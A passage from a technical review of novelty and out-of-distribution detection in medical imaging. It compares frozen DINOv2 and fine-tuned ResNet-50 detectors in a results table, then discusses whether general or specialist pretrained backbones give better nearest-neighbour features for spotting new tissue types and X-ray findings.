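| Frozen DINOv2, kNN | 69.1% | 0.3% | 67.4% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, MSP | 41.3% | 49.8% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, kNN | 48.4% | 31.3% | 40.0% | 13.2% |
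| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, MD | 51.4% | 13.7% | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Frozen DINOv2, then ResNet-50, both kNN | 49.6% | 1.5% | 41.5% | 0.2% |

Frozen DINOv2 almost always distinguishes satellite photographs from other kinds of images, but it is the worst of these detectors at flagging new types of land. MSP, the simplest baseline, is the best at this. The method in the last row uses DINOv2 to reject images from other domains and the fine-tuned network to check the rest, which keeps most of the strengths of both.

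Fine-tuning DINOv2 itself led to the same trade-off with kNN, as it did with MD in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, so the architecture does not explain this pattern.

Yang and colleagues also address the worry that DINOv2 has already trained on images like the outliers. They assume that it had seen neither colon slides nor chest X-rays, and it separated the two with an error of 0.1%. The test is too easy to be strong evidence, because even MSP on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an error of only 3.3%. Frozen DINOv2 did badly on the harder task of recognizing a new class of tissue.

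### General or specialist pretraining

Specialist pretraining ought to help most with new classes inside a narrow domain, where general features are weakest. The evidence for this comes mainly from tasks other than detecting unfamiliar images. In *CANDOR*, Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026) examined nearest neighbors in frozen feature spaces, which is directly relevant to kNN detection. They measured how often an X-ray with a given finding, such as a collapsed lung, was more similar to the five nearest images without the finding than to the five nearest with it. The rate would be 50% if the features carried no information about the finding.

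On 12 chest findings, the share of positive images that were closer to the wrong group ranged from 27.7% to 46.3% across 11 backbones. RAD-DINO, which uses DINOv2's method but trains on chest X-rays, had the lowest rate. Specialist pretraining can therefore produce better neighborhoods, although a chest model may have trained on the same large public collections that supplied the test images.

Results from classification studies are more mixed. In *Bi-CRCL* (2026), the medical backbones RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP did not consistently beat a general ViT at learning new medical classes in stages. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that DINOv3, trained on natural images, matched or beat medical models on some tasks but did poorly on tissue slides, electron microscopy and PET scans, which differ most from photographs. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for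 Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) found that changing the pretraining source rearranged the features without necessarily grouping the mammograms in a more clinically useful way.

Scale can matter as much as specialization. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) measured how well frozen features preserve small changes to X-rays. AUROC differed by about 7 points between RAD-DINO, which is specialized for X-rays, and a DINOv2 of the same size. It differed by about 10 points between that DINOv2 and the largest DINOv3, which was also trained on far more images.

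No published study appears to have compared general and specialist backbones directly on distance-based novelty detection, and Di Salvo and colleagues leave specialist backbones to future work. MIDOG would be a convenient first test because general backbones already have MD results there. A researcher could apply MD to a pathology model of similar size, after checking that its pretraining data excludes the test slides. Using outliers from the same scanner as the familiar images would make it much clearer whether either model had detected a new kind of tissue.
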